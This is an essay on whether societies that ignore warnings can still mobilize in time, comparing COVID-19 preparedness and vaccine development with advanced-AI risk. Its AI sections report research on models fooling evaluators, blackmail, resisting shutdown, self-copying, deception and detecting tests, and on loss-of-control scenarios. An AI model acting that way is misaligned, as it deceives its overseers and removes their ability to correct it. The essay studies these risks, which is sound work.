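# Late but fast: whether societies that ignore warnings can mobilize in time, from COVID-19 to AI risk

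## What is the "late but fast" pattern, and why does it matter for AI risk?

"Late but fast" describes one way societies respond to large dangers. They do little while experts are only forecasting the danger, react slowly when it arrives, and then do in months what usually takes years. The COVID-19 pandemic is the standard example. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), an expert panel, called for seven urgent actions in its *Annual Report 2019*. The National Academy of Medicine's *World at risk from deadly pandemics* relays the board's warning that a fast-moving pathogen could kill tens of millions of people. Earlier panels had said similar things, but many of their recommendations were poorly implemented or not implemented at all, according to CIDRAP's account of the GPMB report, *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*.

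Three months later the virus appeared, and governments lost more time. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025). Yet that December, nurses in Britain and the United States were vaccinating people against a virus that had no name a year before. A new vaccine typically takes ten years. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme, cut that to ten months, according to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

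People who write about the risks of advanced AI have drawn opposite lessons from this record, and which lesson is right affects when governments should act. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If societies can reliably respond late but fast, governments can escape the dilemma by waiting for proof and then moving quickly, but waiting is risky if COVID-19 was a special case.

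### The stages of a late response

The *warning period* is the time when experts describe a threat that has not yet done visible harm. For a coronavirus pandemic, it began in 2003 at the latest, when SARS, a deadly coronavirus disease, spread abroad from China. A second one, MERS, followed in 2012. *Onset* is when the threat begins to do harm, whether or not anyone has noticed. A threat becomes *concrete* when its harm is visible, people attribute that harm to its cause, and those who can act accept the threat as real. *Mobilization* is a shift of money, authority and people to one problem on a scale that ordinary politics would not allow. There may also be a *point of no return*, after which no available response can prevent the worst outcome.

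In 2020 the parts of "concrete" arrived weeks apart. The harm was visible by 31 December 2019, when the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO) picked up a notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, though people had fallen ill earlier. By 9 January Chinese authorities had traced the outbreak to a new coronavirus, according to WHO's (2020) timeline. Acceptance took much longer. On 23 January WHO's emergency committee split evenly over whether to declare an international emergency, because several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. When WHO declared one on 30 January, there were 98 cases and no deaths outside China. On 24 February, four weeks before Britain's lockdown, a joint mission of WHO and China warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

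| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | SARS spreads internationally | Warning period |
| 2012 | Doctors identify MERS | Warning period |
| September 2019 | The GPMB publishes its first report | Warning period |
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office picks up the Wuhan notice | Harm visible, onset already past |
| 11 January 2020 | A Shanghai team posts the genetic sequence of the virus | Cause known |
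| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international emergency | Acceptance begins |
| 16 and 23 March 2020 | The UK announces stringent restrictions, then a lockdown | Mobilization of authority |
| 15 May 2020 | The White House announces Operation Warp Speed | Mobilization of money and industry |
| 8 December 2020 | The UK begins its vaccination programme | Result |
| 14 December 2020 | The US begins vaccinating | Result |

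Accounts differ slightly on when the sequence was made public. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* says a team led by Yong-zhen Zhang of Fudan University posted it on an open platform on 11 January, while an earlier WHO timeline says China shared it publicly on 12 January.

"Late" therefore covers two failures. Governments were late to prepare throughout the warning period, and they were late to react after onset. In the UK, 83 days passed between the Wuhan notice and the lockdown. Either failure can occur without the other, but in the UK poor preparation contributed to the slow reaction. Hallett found that ministers appreciated the threat too slowly, partly because they trusted misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. A test and trace system too weak for a pandemic then made a lockdown more likely. She also found many of the same failings in the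 autumn of 2020, before a second wave that scientists had predicted from early on. The threat was clearly concrete by then, so concreteness alone does not guarantee a prompt reaction.

How fast a response seems also depends on when the count starts. The first dose of the British programme, the first in the world by the Inquiry's account, came 332 days after the sequence was posted. Operation Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021, according to the US Defense Department's archived page on *Operation Warp Speed*. The first American injections came only seven months after the programme was announced, so the ten months in the working paper must start before the programme did. Some of the speed therefore came from work that was already under way when the large mobilization began. The programme mostly added money, coordination and overlap between steps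 that companies normally take one after another. For example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that trial phases overlapped.

### What people fear from advanced AI

The central fear is *loss of control*, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do a wide variety of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is more likely if the systems are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

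Misalignment can arise even when nobody means harm. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour, and the reward may be a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure is dangerous in a toy setting, but a far more capable system with an equally mistaken aim might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, because being corrected would stop it from reaching that aim.

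Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that safety measures might still contain a misaligned system, while a perfectly aligned one would stay controllable anyway. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system to have both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and to be deployed in a way that gives it the access and opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about whether all three conditions will ever be met. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

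Experiments have not settled whether people could lose control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "possible early warnings" from controlled tests, including blackmail and attempts by models to preserve themselves or copy themselves elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The studies covered systems up to mid-2025, and none gave strong evidence that laboratory behaviour carries over to real use. On the laboratory evidence alone, loss of control is still in the warning period.

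How long that period lasts, and what follows it, depends on *takeoff*, the passage of AI from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one days to months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Victoria Krakovna (2020) adopts this definition in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades, so it would be hard to miss. AI would have changed the economy, and probably society, well before it surpassed people. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum essay, rates a slow takeoff as more likely to go well overall, but not clearly safe.

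A slow takeoff also leaves more room for a *warning shot*, an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but small enough to recover from. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares this to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew of Soviet scientific advances but remained complacent until the shock of the launch made them see what those advances meant. By 1959, the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

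### Two readings of one record

The hopeful reading is older than COVID-19. Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once it becomes urgent. One reason is that extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Forecasters also blur predictions (this will happen) with warnings (this will happen unless someone acts), so when people do act, the prediction looks too pessimistic. Schubert's examples include the Y2K computer bug and forecasts of resource shortages. The vaccines of 2020 also fit this pattern. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applied the argument to AI, pointing to the burst of government attention in 2023, when the technology had done little harm.

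The argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that nobody will react, but it is a weaker basis for predicting success. Schubert offered it only as one consideration among several, and readers responded with cases in which people failed to prevent disaster, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. No one in that exchange had a representative sample of warnings.

The worried reading has a weaker and a stronger version. Krakovna's version concerns competence. A slow takeoff is supposed to help because institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She argued that COVID-19 offered all of those chances and most institutions failed to use them. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity, and most did not. She wrote in 2020, before the vaccines, so her evidence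 covers only the late half of the pattern.

The stronger version of the pessimistic argument accepts that societies would mobilize fast but denies that this would help. People died because of delay in 2020, but society as a whole still had time to act, since those who survived until December could still be vaccinated. An AI system that resists correction might take away that chance. Uuk and colleagues note that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident, attribute it or recover from it, which would leave them with neither a concrete threat to respond to nor a second chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further and hold that a superintelligence would give no warning shots at all. All of this depends on a point of no return coming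 soon after the first clear signs, which the hopeful side doubts.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum essay written late in the pandemic, predicts a middling response. A reader asked what follows if humanity dies in the middling outcome too. A middling response was enough to get most people through COVID-19, but whether it would be enough for AI depends more on the threat than on the response.

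### What a late rush needs

Schubert and Yudkowsky and Soares hold very different views in this debate, but they give similar accounts of how late responses fail. Schubert thought sleepwalking more likely when a catastrophe comes too fast, when people cannot easily observe it or do not find it urgent, when conflict or free-riding blocks action, and when the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the alarming event never comes, that it comes too late, or that the world's response is misguided and confused. A successful late response therefore requires that an alarming event happens, that it happens early enough to act on, and that the world responds to it sensibly.

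A society that mobilizes late needs a visible signal to act on. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the signal was visible in hospital wards and death counts, and a laboratory test could tie each case to the virus. Misaligned AI may be harder to see because models can now often detect when they are being tested. The *Singapore Consensus* ranks this problem among the new difficulties for safety testing.

Responding late but fast works only if enough time remains after the signal. Suppose the threat becomes concrete at time *c*, an effective response takes a period *r*, and the point of no return is at time *n*. The response succeeds only if *c* + *r* comes before *n*. Mobilization shortens *r*, and in 2020 it did so enormously. But *r* was still most of a year, which was enough because society as a whole never reached *n*. In a fast AI takeoff, the time between *c* and *n* might be a few weeks.

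A late response also needs effective measures to carry out. Vaccine developers in 2020 had the sequence of the virus within two weeks of the Wuhan notice, and they could draw on years of research on SARS and MERS, so money and authority could speed up their work. Alignment, as Bengio and colleagues put it, remains an open scientific problem. If nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe when the danger becomes clear, the useful emergency measures are those that stop or contain such systems, and governments would have to be able to carry them out in the time left.

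## What do governments do with warnings between emergencies, and why so little?

Before 2020, governments responded to pandemic warnings mainly with plans, exercises and research grants. The research gave vaccine developers most of what they needed in January 2020. The plans and exercises helped much less, because officials used them to identify and record fairly accurately what would go wrong, but left most of it unfixed.

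### Two rehearsals

In October 2016, more than 950 people from Whitehall departments, six prisons and other organisations took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic in Britain. In the scenario, the virus could affect half of the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people, and a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Ministers attended mock meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The organisers judged that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic (Public Health England, *Annex B*, 2020).

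Some organisations had taken part without a plan, and others had written theirs only months before. The national strategy referred to bodies that no longer existed. Local organisations were relying on what their staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that memory was fading. Local responders also doubted that social care could look after the patients hospitals planned to send there.

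Cygnus also had a large gap. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), its designers did not intend it to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. The scenario began in week seven, when the virus was already everywhere and there was little left to prevent, so participants discussed mass burials and the rationing of hospital care.

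The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, took place in August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario. Tourists in China fall ill with a new respiratory virus, a bird flu, and carry it home by air. It reaches the United States through Chicago, and forecasters expect 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the country.

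HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. The main federal disaster fund was probably out of reach, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as someone identified the virus. Any delay in getting it would push back the vaccine and let other countries buy up the protective equipment. American factories could not make enough of almost anything the response required, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not fill the gap, since every country would want the same goods at once.

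The covering memo is dated 9 December 2019, 22 days before the Wuhan notice, which was too little time to build factories. But HHS had designed the exercises because of what it had learned in 2009 and in the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, so some of these weaknesses were old.

### What Britain did with its lessons

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other diseases ("ready for flu, ready for anything"), but they virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 came.

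The strategy also assumed that the government would manage the effects of a pandemic and rely on people to follow advice voluntarily. The National Health Service in England had a separate programme for dangerous infections such as Ebola, which routinely traced contacts and isolated patients. Neither approach suited COVID-19. Hallett argued that if officials had considered the two together, they would have had a tracing system they could scale up.

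But preparing for flu explains only part of the failure, because much of the unfinished work would have helped against any respiratory virus. Testing, tracing, isolation, extra hospital and care capacity, and border controls had come up frequently in exercises between 2003 and 2016. One of these, Exercise Iris, simulated a MERS outbreak in Scotland, so at least some officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus. The need for protective equipment also came up in that exercise.

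The UK government accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus, and says in *Annex A* that it has "taken forward" action on every one. All four nations had set up groups to do the work, but Hallett, citing an internal progress table, found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. Both accounts can be true, since officials can work on an action for years without finishing it.

| Nation | Group in charge | State of the work by January 2020 |
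|---|---|---|
| England | Pandemic Flu Readiness Board | Two years behind schedule; a draft bill complete, but not the plans for extra health and care capacity or the review of the 2011 strategy |
| Scotland | Scottish Pandemic Flu Preparedness Board | No meetings between November 2018 and June 2019; 8 of the 22 recommendations incomplete |
| Wales | Wales Pandemic Flu Readiness Board | Incomplete, apparently because members were waiting for the UK board to update the strategy |
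| Northern Ireland | Pandemic Flu Oversight Group, with a working group from 2019 | Guidance on extra health and care capacity on hold through 2019 and not resumed |

The draft bill was the clearest success, since ministers could quickly turn it into emergency legislation in 2020. A bill is also about the easiest kind of preparation to keep, because storing it costs nothing, while keeping spare staff in care homes costs money every year.

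Brexit is the most obvious cause of the delays. From 2018, civil servants had to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, an effort called Operation Yellowhammer. Reed's BBC report, *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, counted almost 20 streams of pandemic work in the health department that officials slowed, paused or stopped. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board did not meet for a year. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, by bringing in about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of critical medicines and better knowledge of supply chains.

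Hallett acknowledged some of these benefits but did not accept Brexit as the whole explanation. The board was due to finish in 2018 and would have missed that date even without Brexit. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had led the Cabinet Office to reassign staff. Cygnus was also late, because the Ebola outbreak had interrupted its planning in 2014. A small team responsible for both current emergencies, such as floods, and pandemic planning will usually postpone the pandemic work.

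Money and staff were part of the problem, but officials also produced long documents when the country needed laboratories and contact tracers. People changed jobs and took their knowledge with them. Few outsiders could complain that the government had not finished applying the lessons of Cygnus, because it had not intended to publish the report.

Scientists had little opportunity to warn about viruses other than influenza. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that tasks from ministers and officials left the group no time for the unexpected. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, the health department had never asked it to plan for any pandemic but influenza. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, later thought he should have asked whether the experts were answering the right questions, which would have taken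 unusual curiosity but no expertise.

### Empty shelves and a flattering score

The United States had made a similar mistake with masks. Its Strategic National Stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 masks in the 2009 pandemic, and later governments did not replace most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million that had not expired. The Department of Health and Human Services thought a severe pandemic might require up to 3.5 billion in a year.

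A coronavirus vaccine also went unfinished. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who lead a vaccine centre in Houston, had developed one against SARS and made a batch by 2016. They could not find money for human trials, because SARS had disappeared more than a decade earlier and no company expected a market. A completed trial would have given developers some early evidence about safety and dosing for a closely related disease, even if the vaccine had not worked against COVID-19.

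Few people outside these programmes would have guessed how thin the preparations were. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, but both went on to have among the higher COVID-19 death rates of rich countries. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, by Enoch Abbey and colleagues, compares the scores of OECD members with their early results in 2020.

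A later analysis was more favorable to the index. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, used estimates of excess deaths instead of official counts and adjusted for the age of each population. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States remained an exception, with many deaths despite its high score. The index probably measured real differences in countries' resources, but it was a poor guide to how well the best-equipped governments would use them, so a high ranking was little reason for reassurance.

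### What researchers had built

While the masks ran down, researchers were solving most of the early problems of making a vaccine against a coronavirus.

A developer first has to choose which part of the virus to target. Work on SARS and MERS had already pointed to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Antibodies that block the spike can stop an infection, so developers in January 2020 didn't have to spend months searching for a target.

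The spike protein is a difficult vaccine target because it changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has before fusion, but when cells make the spike without the rest of the virus, it tends to collapse into the later shape. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Dartmouth and the Scripps Research Institute published a solution for MERS in 2017, which was to replace two of the protein's building blocks with proline, a stiff one, at a point where the spike has to bend. Vaccine designers made the same change to the spike of the COVID-19 virus within days of seeing its sequence. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used it in their vaccines.

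The next problem is to get the spike into the body. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries the instructions for a protein, and the recipient's own cells make it. For years this was impractical because injected RNA caused inflammation and broke down quickly. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically changing one of RNA's building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. Other researchers learned to wrap RNA in tiny droplets of fat, which protect it and carry it into cells. In 2018, American regulators approved a drug that used such droplets. By then a company could make a vaccine against a new virus by changing the RNA sequence and keeping most of the process the same.

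RNA vaccines needed funding before there was a market for them. In the early 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a programme to develop vaccines and treatments made from DNA and RNA, because it wanted to protect soldiers against diseases that nobody could predict. In 2013 it awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, a young company without a product. Over the next few years Moderna tested RNA vaccines against other viruses in people. When COVID-19 came, the company already knew roughly what doses people could tolerate and how to make vaccines suitable for a trial.

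BARDA, an office in HHS that Congress created in 2006, pays for the later and more expensive stages of development, when funding for promising products often runs out. It had supported Moderna's work on a Zika vaccine since 2016 and held contracts with several large manufacturers, so in early 2020 it could begin with companies it knew and staff who understood vaccine production.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017, had money it could commit without waiting for a legislature. On 23 January 2020, the day WHO's emergency committee split, CEPI announced funding for three COVID-19 vaccines. It had also supported a MERS vaccine at Oxford University, where researchers put the gene for the MERS spike protein into a harmless chimpanzee virus. For COVID-19, they replaced that gene with the one for the new coronavirus's spike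 protein.

A comparison with SARS best shows how much time this groundwork saved. NIH began a human trial of a SARS vaccine about 20 months after scientists published the virus's genome in 2003. In 2020, a Shanghai team posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January, Moderna and NIH settled on a vaccine sequence on 13 January, and a volunteer received the first dose 63 days later, on 16 March. The groundwork thus saved about a year and a half before any large mobilization began. It saved much less time in the later stages, in which thousands of volunteers have to be exposed to the disease and factories have to make hundreds of millions of doses.

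Some coronavirus research lost its funding, while other research continued and helped make the rapid response to COVID-19 possible. The Houston vaccine probably stalled because it needed a sponsor for expensive trials against one disease that had disappeared. Protein design and RNA chemistry were cheaper and had many uses, so ordinary research budgets could cover them. MERS also kept some interest in coronaviruses alive after 2012. Although governments had not deliberately prepared a rapid response to a new coronavirus, they had funded a range of research, and enough of it happened to be useful.

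### Why harm moves governments when forecasts do not

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) describes a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them afterwards. The American economist Anthony Downs described much the same pattern in 1972 in *Up and Down with Ecology*. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know of a problem while the public ignores it. A dramatic event then alarms people, who at first believe that society can solve the problem quickly. Later they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They lose interest, and their attention moves to another problem.

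Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive it, so the problem gets more steady attention than it did before. The phrase "panic and neglect" leaves out this pattern, which fits the pandemic record well. Congress created BARDA after the anthrax letters of 2001, SARS and a scare over bird flu. CEPI and the monitoring board both came out of the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Part of the groundwork for the vaccines came from what was set up during earlier panics.

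An alarm helps most if somebody already has a proposal ready. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately, and that a "policy window" opens when they line up. The window may close soon, and there is usually no time to invent a policy while it is open, so people who want change have to prepare a proposal beforehand and wait. Britain's draft flu bill was one such proposal.

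In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows. A "focusing event" is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in American politics. Earthquakes led to more sustained attention than hurricanes, partly because an organised group of experts could use each new earthquake to press for better policy.

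A forecast has none of these features. The monitoring board published its report on 18 September 2019, but nothing made buying masks more urgent that day than the day before. Most of the board's targets had a deadline of September 2020, which was quick for an international body but too late for COVID-19.

Britain had also had almost no focusing events of its own. According to figures Hallett compiled, it had four SARS cases and no deaths, and five MERS cases and three deaths. South Korea reformed its disease control system after a large hospital outbreak of MERS in 2015. The comparison suggests that governments act mainly when their own citizens are harmed, although one country's experience cannot prove it.

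Elections may explain why alarm so rarely leads to preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) used county-level records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where it had spent more, after accounting for the damage and for lasting differences between counties. The party gained votes for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness.

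They then related earlier preparedness spending to later damage, and estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. If that is even roughly right, politicians were passing up a very good investment because voters gave them no credit for it. But the estimate comes from storms, floods and similar disasters, and is based on observed differences in spending rather than an experiment. It does not imply that a dollar spent on pandemic plans would have saved $15 in 2020, particularly if the plans were like Britain's.

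Voters may also have good reason to reward disaster relief more than prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (2019), by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, models voters who cannot tell whether a politician spends on prevention because the danger is real or because friends will get the contracts. Voters can see that a flooded town needs relief, but they cannot see the flood that a barrier would prevent. It can therefore make sense for them to reward only relief, even though this leaves everyone worse prepared. If so, better information about risks would do more good than scolding voters for being short-sighted.

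### Was it reasonable to ignore the warnings?

Officials at the time did not know which warning would come true. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, or about 185 a year. Very few threatened to become a pandemic. British officials also had to think about floods, terrorism and the possibility of a no-deal Brexit on a set date. A government that prepared fully for every danger its experts described would have little money left for anything else.

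The 2009 swine flu pandemic also gave ministers reason to suspect that little harm would follow the next warning. Britain officially recorded only 457 deaths from it, and its impact was smaller than that of a typical flu season.

I find this a good defence of ignoring any single warning but a poor defence of what governments did, because pandemics as a class were not remote. In Hallett's table of past outbreaks, five respiratory pandemics killed a million people or more between 1889 and 2019, about one every 26 years, which is a chance of roughly 4 per cent in any given year. A minister who stays in office for two years has a better than nine in ten chance of not facing one, so ignoring the risk is sensible for the minister's career. It is not sensible for the country, which will almost certainly face several in a century.

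Officials could prepare without knowing which virus would come. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that it was impossible to prepare a specific response to every eventuality, but that some general capabilities were useful in many of them. Testing laboratories and spare hospital capacity would help in most epidemics. DARPA was interested in RNA for the same reason, and RNA worked so well because it did not depend on knowing the disease in advance.

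The strongest evidence against the defence is that Britain's government accepted all 22 lessons of Cygnus, rather than rejecting them as too expensive, and then failed to carry most of them through. Moving staff to Brexit planning may have been a fair choice in 2018, but it cannot explain why exercises had been revealing the same problems since 2003.

### What has happened since 2021

COVID-19 was a very large focusing event. If visible harm were enough to produce lasting preparation, we should see that preparation in the years since 2021.

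Operation Warp Speed, the organisation that ran the American vaccine effort, did not last long. The Biden administration dropped the name in early 2021, and the Defense Department's role ended that December. HHS took over the remaining tasks with a new coordinating office. An emergency programme has no reason to continue at full size once the doses exist, but HHS would have to rebuild the partnership between military logisticians and health officials, one of the programme's unusual features, in another pandemic. Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, which the Trump administration left largely without staff in 2025.

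In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In May, HHS had already cancelled a large contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways, and said the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. HHS had also announced a $500 million programme to develop vaccines against whole families of viruses using inactivated virus, an older technique. Such a vaccine would be very valuable if it worked, but it would not replace mRNA's advantage of letting developers begin within days of seeing a new virus's genetic sequence.

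The United States also left WHO in January 2026, after President Trump gave the required one year's notice in January 2025. American scientists can still exchange data with colleagues abroad, but the country gave up its vote and formal place in the organisation through which governments report outbreaks to each other.

Other countries moved in the opposite direction. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. One of its central bargains resembles a request the monitoring board made in 2019. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic products available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation. The details are left to an annex, which members must adopt before the agreement can open for signature.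 When they approved the main text, they set May 2026 as the target for the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Even if the treaty succeeds, it will have taken most of a decade from the pandemic that inspired it.

Amended international health rules, in force since September 2025, add a new top level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The monitoring board had instead wanted triggers that would mobilize countries before WHO declared an international emergency. Adding a higher level does little to get governments to act sooner on lower-level warnings.

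Britain has done better than simple neglect would predict. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, the Inquiry gave the country's four governments six months to respond to its first report, and Hallett commented on their replies in January 2025. In its reply, the UK government promised to keep monitoring its own commitments. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, a large national pandemic exercise, about nine years after Cygnus. Hallett had recommended one at least every three years. The government also now makes an annual statement on resilience to Parliament, though Hallett complained in 2024 that the plans for it contained no deadlines against which to judge performance.

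The UK government's 2026 reply to the Inquiry's second report concentrates on its 19 formal recommendations and passes other findings to policy teams. This is an orderly way to answer an inquiry, but a government that wanted the less convenient findings to fade could answer the same way, and its intent is unclear from the reply alone. The government also accepted every recommendation from Cygnus. A better test will be how many of the lessons from Pegasus remain incomplete in three years.

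Much of the technical capacity gained during COVID-19 has survived. Scientists know far more about mRNA vaccines than they did in 2019, and several companies can make them at scale. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Moderna has built a vaccine plant in Oxfordshire under a ten-year partnership with the British government. Downs would have expected something like this, since institutions and knowledge outlast the alarm that got them funded.

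His cycle explains less about the American cancellations. People had lost interest in SARS, but mRNA vaccines became a political cause, and some of their opponents gained the power to stop the work. The research of the 2010s had survived partly because so few people outside the field had heard of it.

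## How late was the response in 2020, and what did the delay cost?

British health officials were tracking the outbreak in Wuhan by 3 January 2020. On 16 March the government first asked everyone to change their daily habits, and a week later it ordered people to stay at home. For most of that time officials misjudged how far the virus had spread, and the mistake did more harm each week because infections were multiplying.

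### Britain from January to March

On 2 January ProMED, a service that warns health workers of emerging diseases, published an update on 27 people in Wuhan with an unexplained pneumonia. England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, sent it the next day to the head of the government's advisory group on new viral threats, according to a BBC account republished by the Saudi Gazette. SAGE, the government's panel of scientific advisers for emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January, and COBR, the government's crisis committee, met two days later. Britain confirmed its first two cases on 31 January. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) set the start of sustained spread at 29 January in its model of the UK epidemic.

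February was the "lost month". As Hallett points out in her statement on the *Module 2 report*, scientists knew by then that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch it, yet they treated it mainly as a matter for health departments. According to the Inquiry's executive summary, as copied in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-month school holidays, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair COBR until 2 March. openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break*, a report from an earlier hearing, says instead that COBR met twice in those days, but that Johnson received no updates about the meetings or anything else for ten days.

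Johnson's staff had some reason to feel calm, because the health secretary, Matt Hancock, was telling them that his department could cope. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's findings that it could not, and that the department's most senior civil servant, Chris Wormald, did not correct Hancock.

Officials also expected the new virus to spread like SARS. People with SARS rarely passed it on before they felt ill, so isolating patients stopped it spreading, and the outbreak ended after six months and 774 deaths. The new virus could spread from people without symptoms. British officials did not assume that it would, and they had few tests, so they counted only a small part of the epidemic.

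By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus had failed. SAGE's experts had not advised giving up containment, because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. BBC News reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give it up.

Some advisers also had a theoretical reason to wait. If people will put up with strict measures only once and for a short time, a government that uses them too early may merely postpone the peak. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, a mathematical study, analyzes this problem but cautions that an epidemic growing as quickly as COVID-19 did leaves practically no time to learn about the disease before deciding. It also notes that measures that look unsustainable may prove sustainable once people know how deadly the disease is. British compliance with the first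 lockdown was high.

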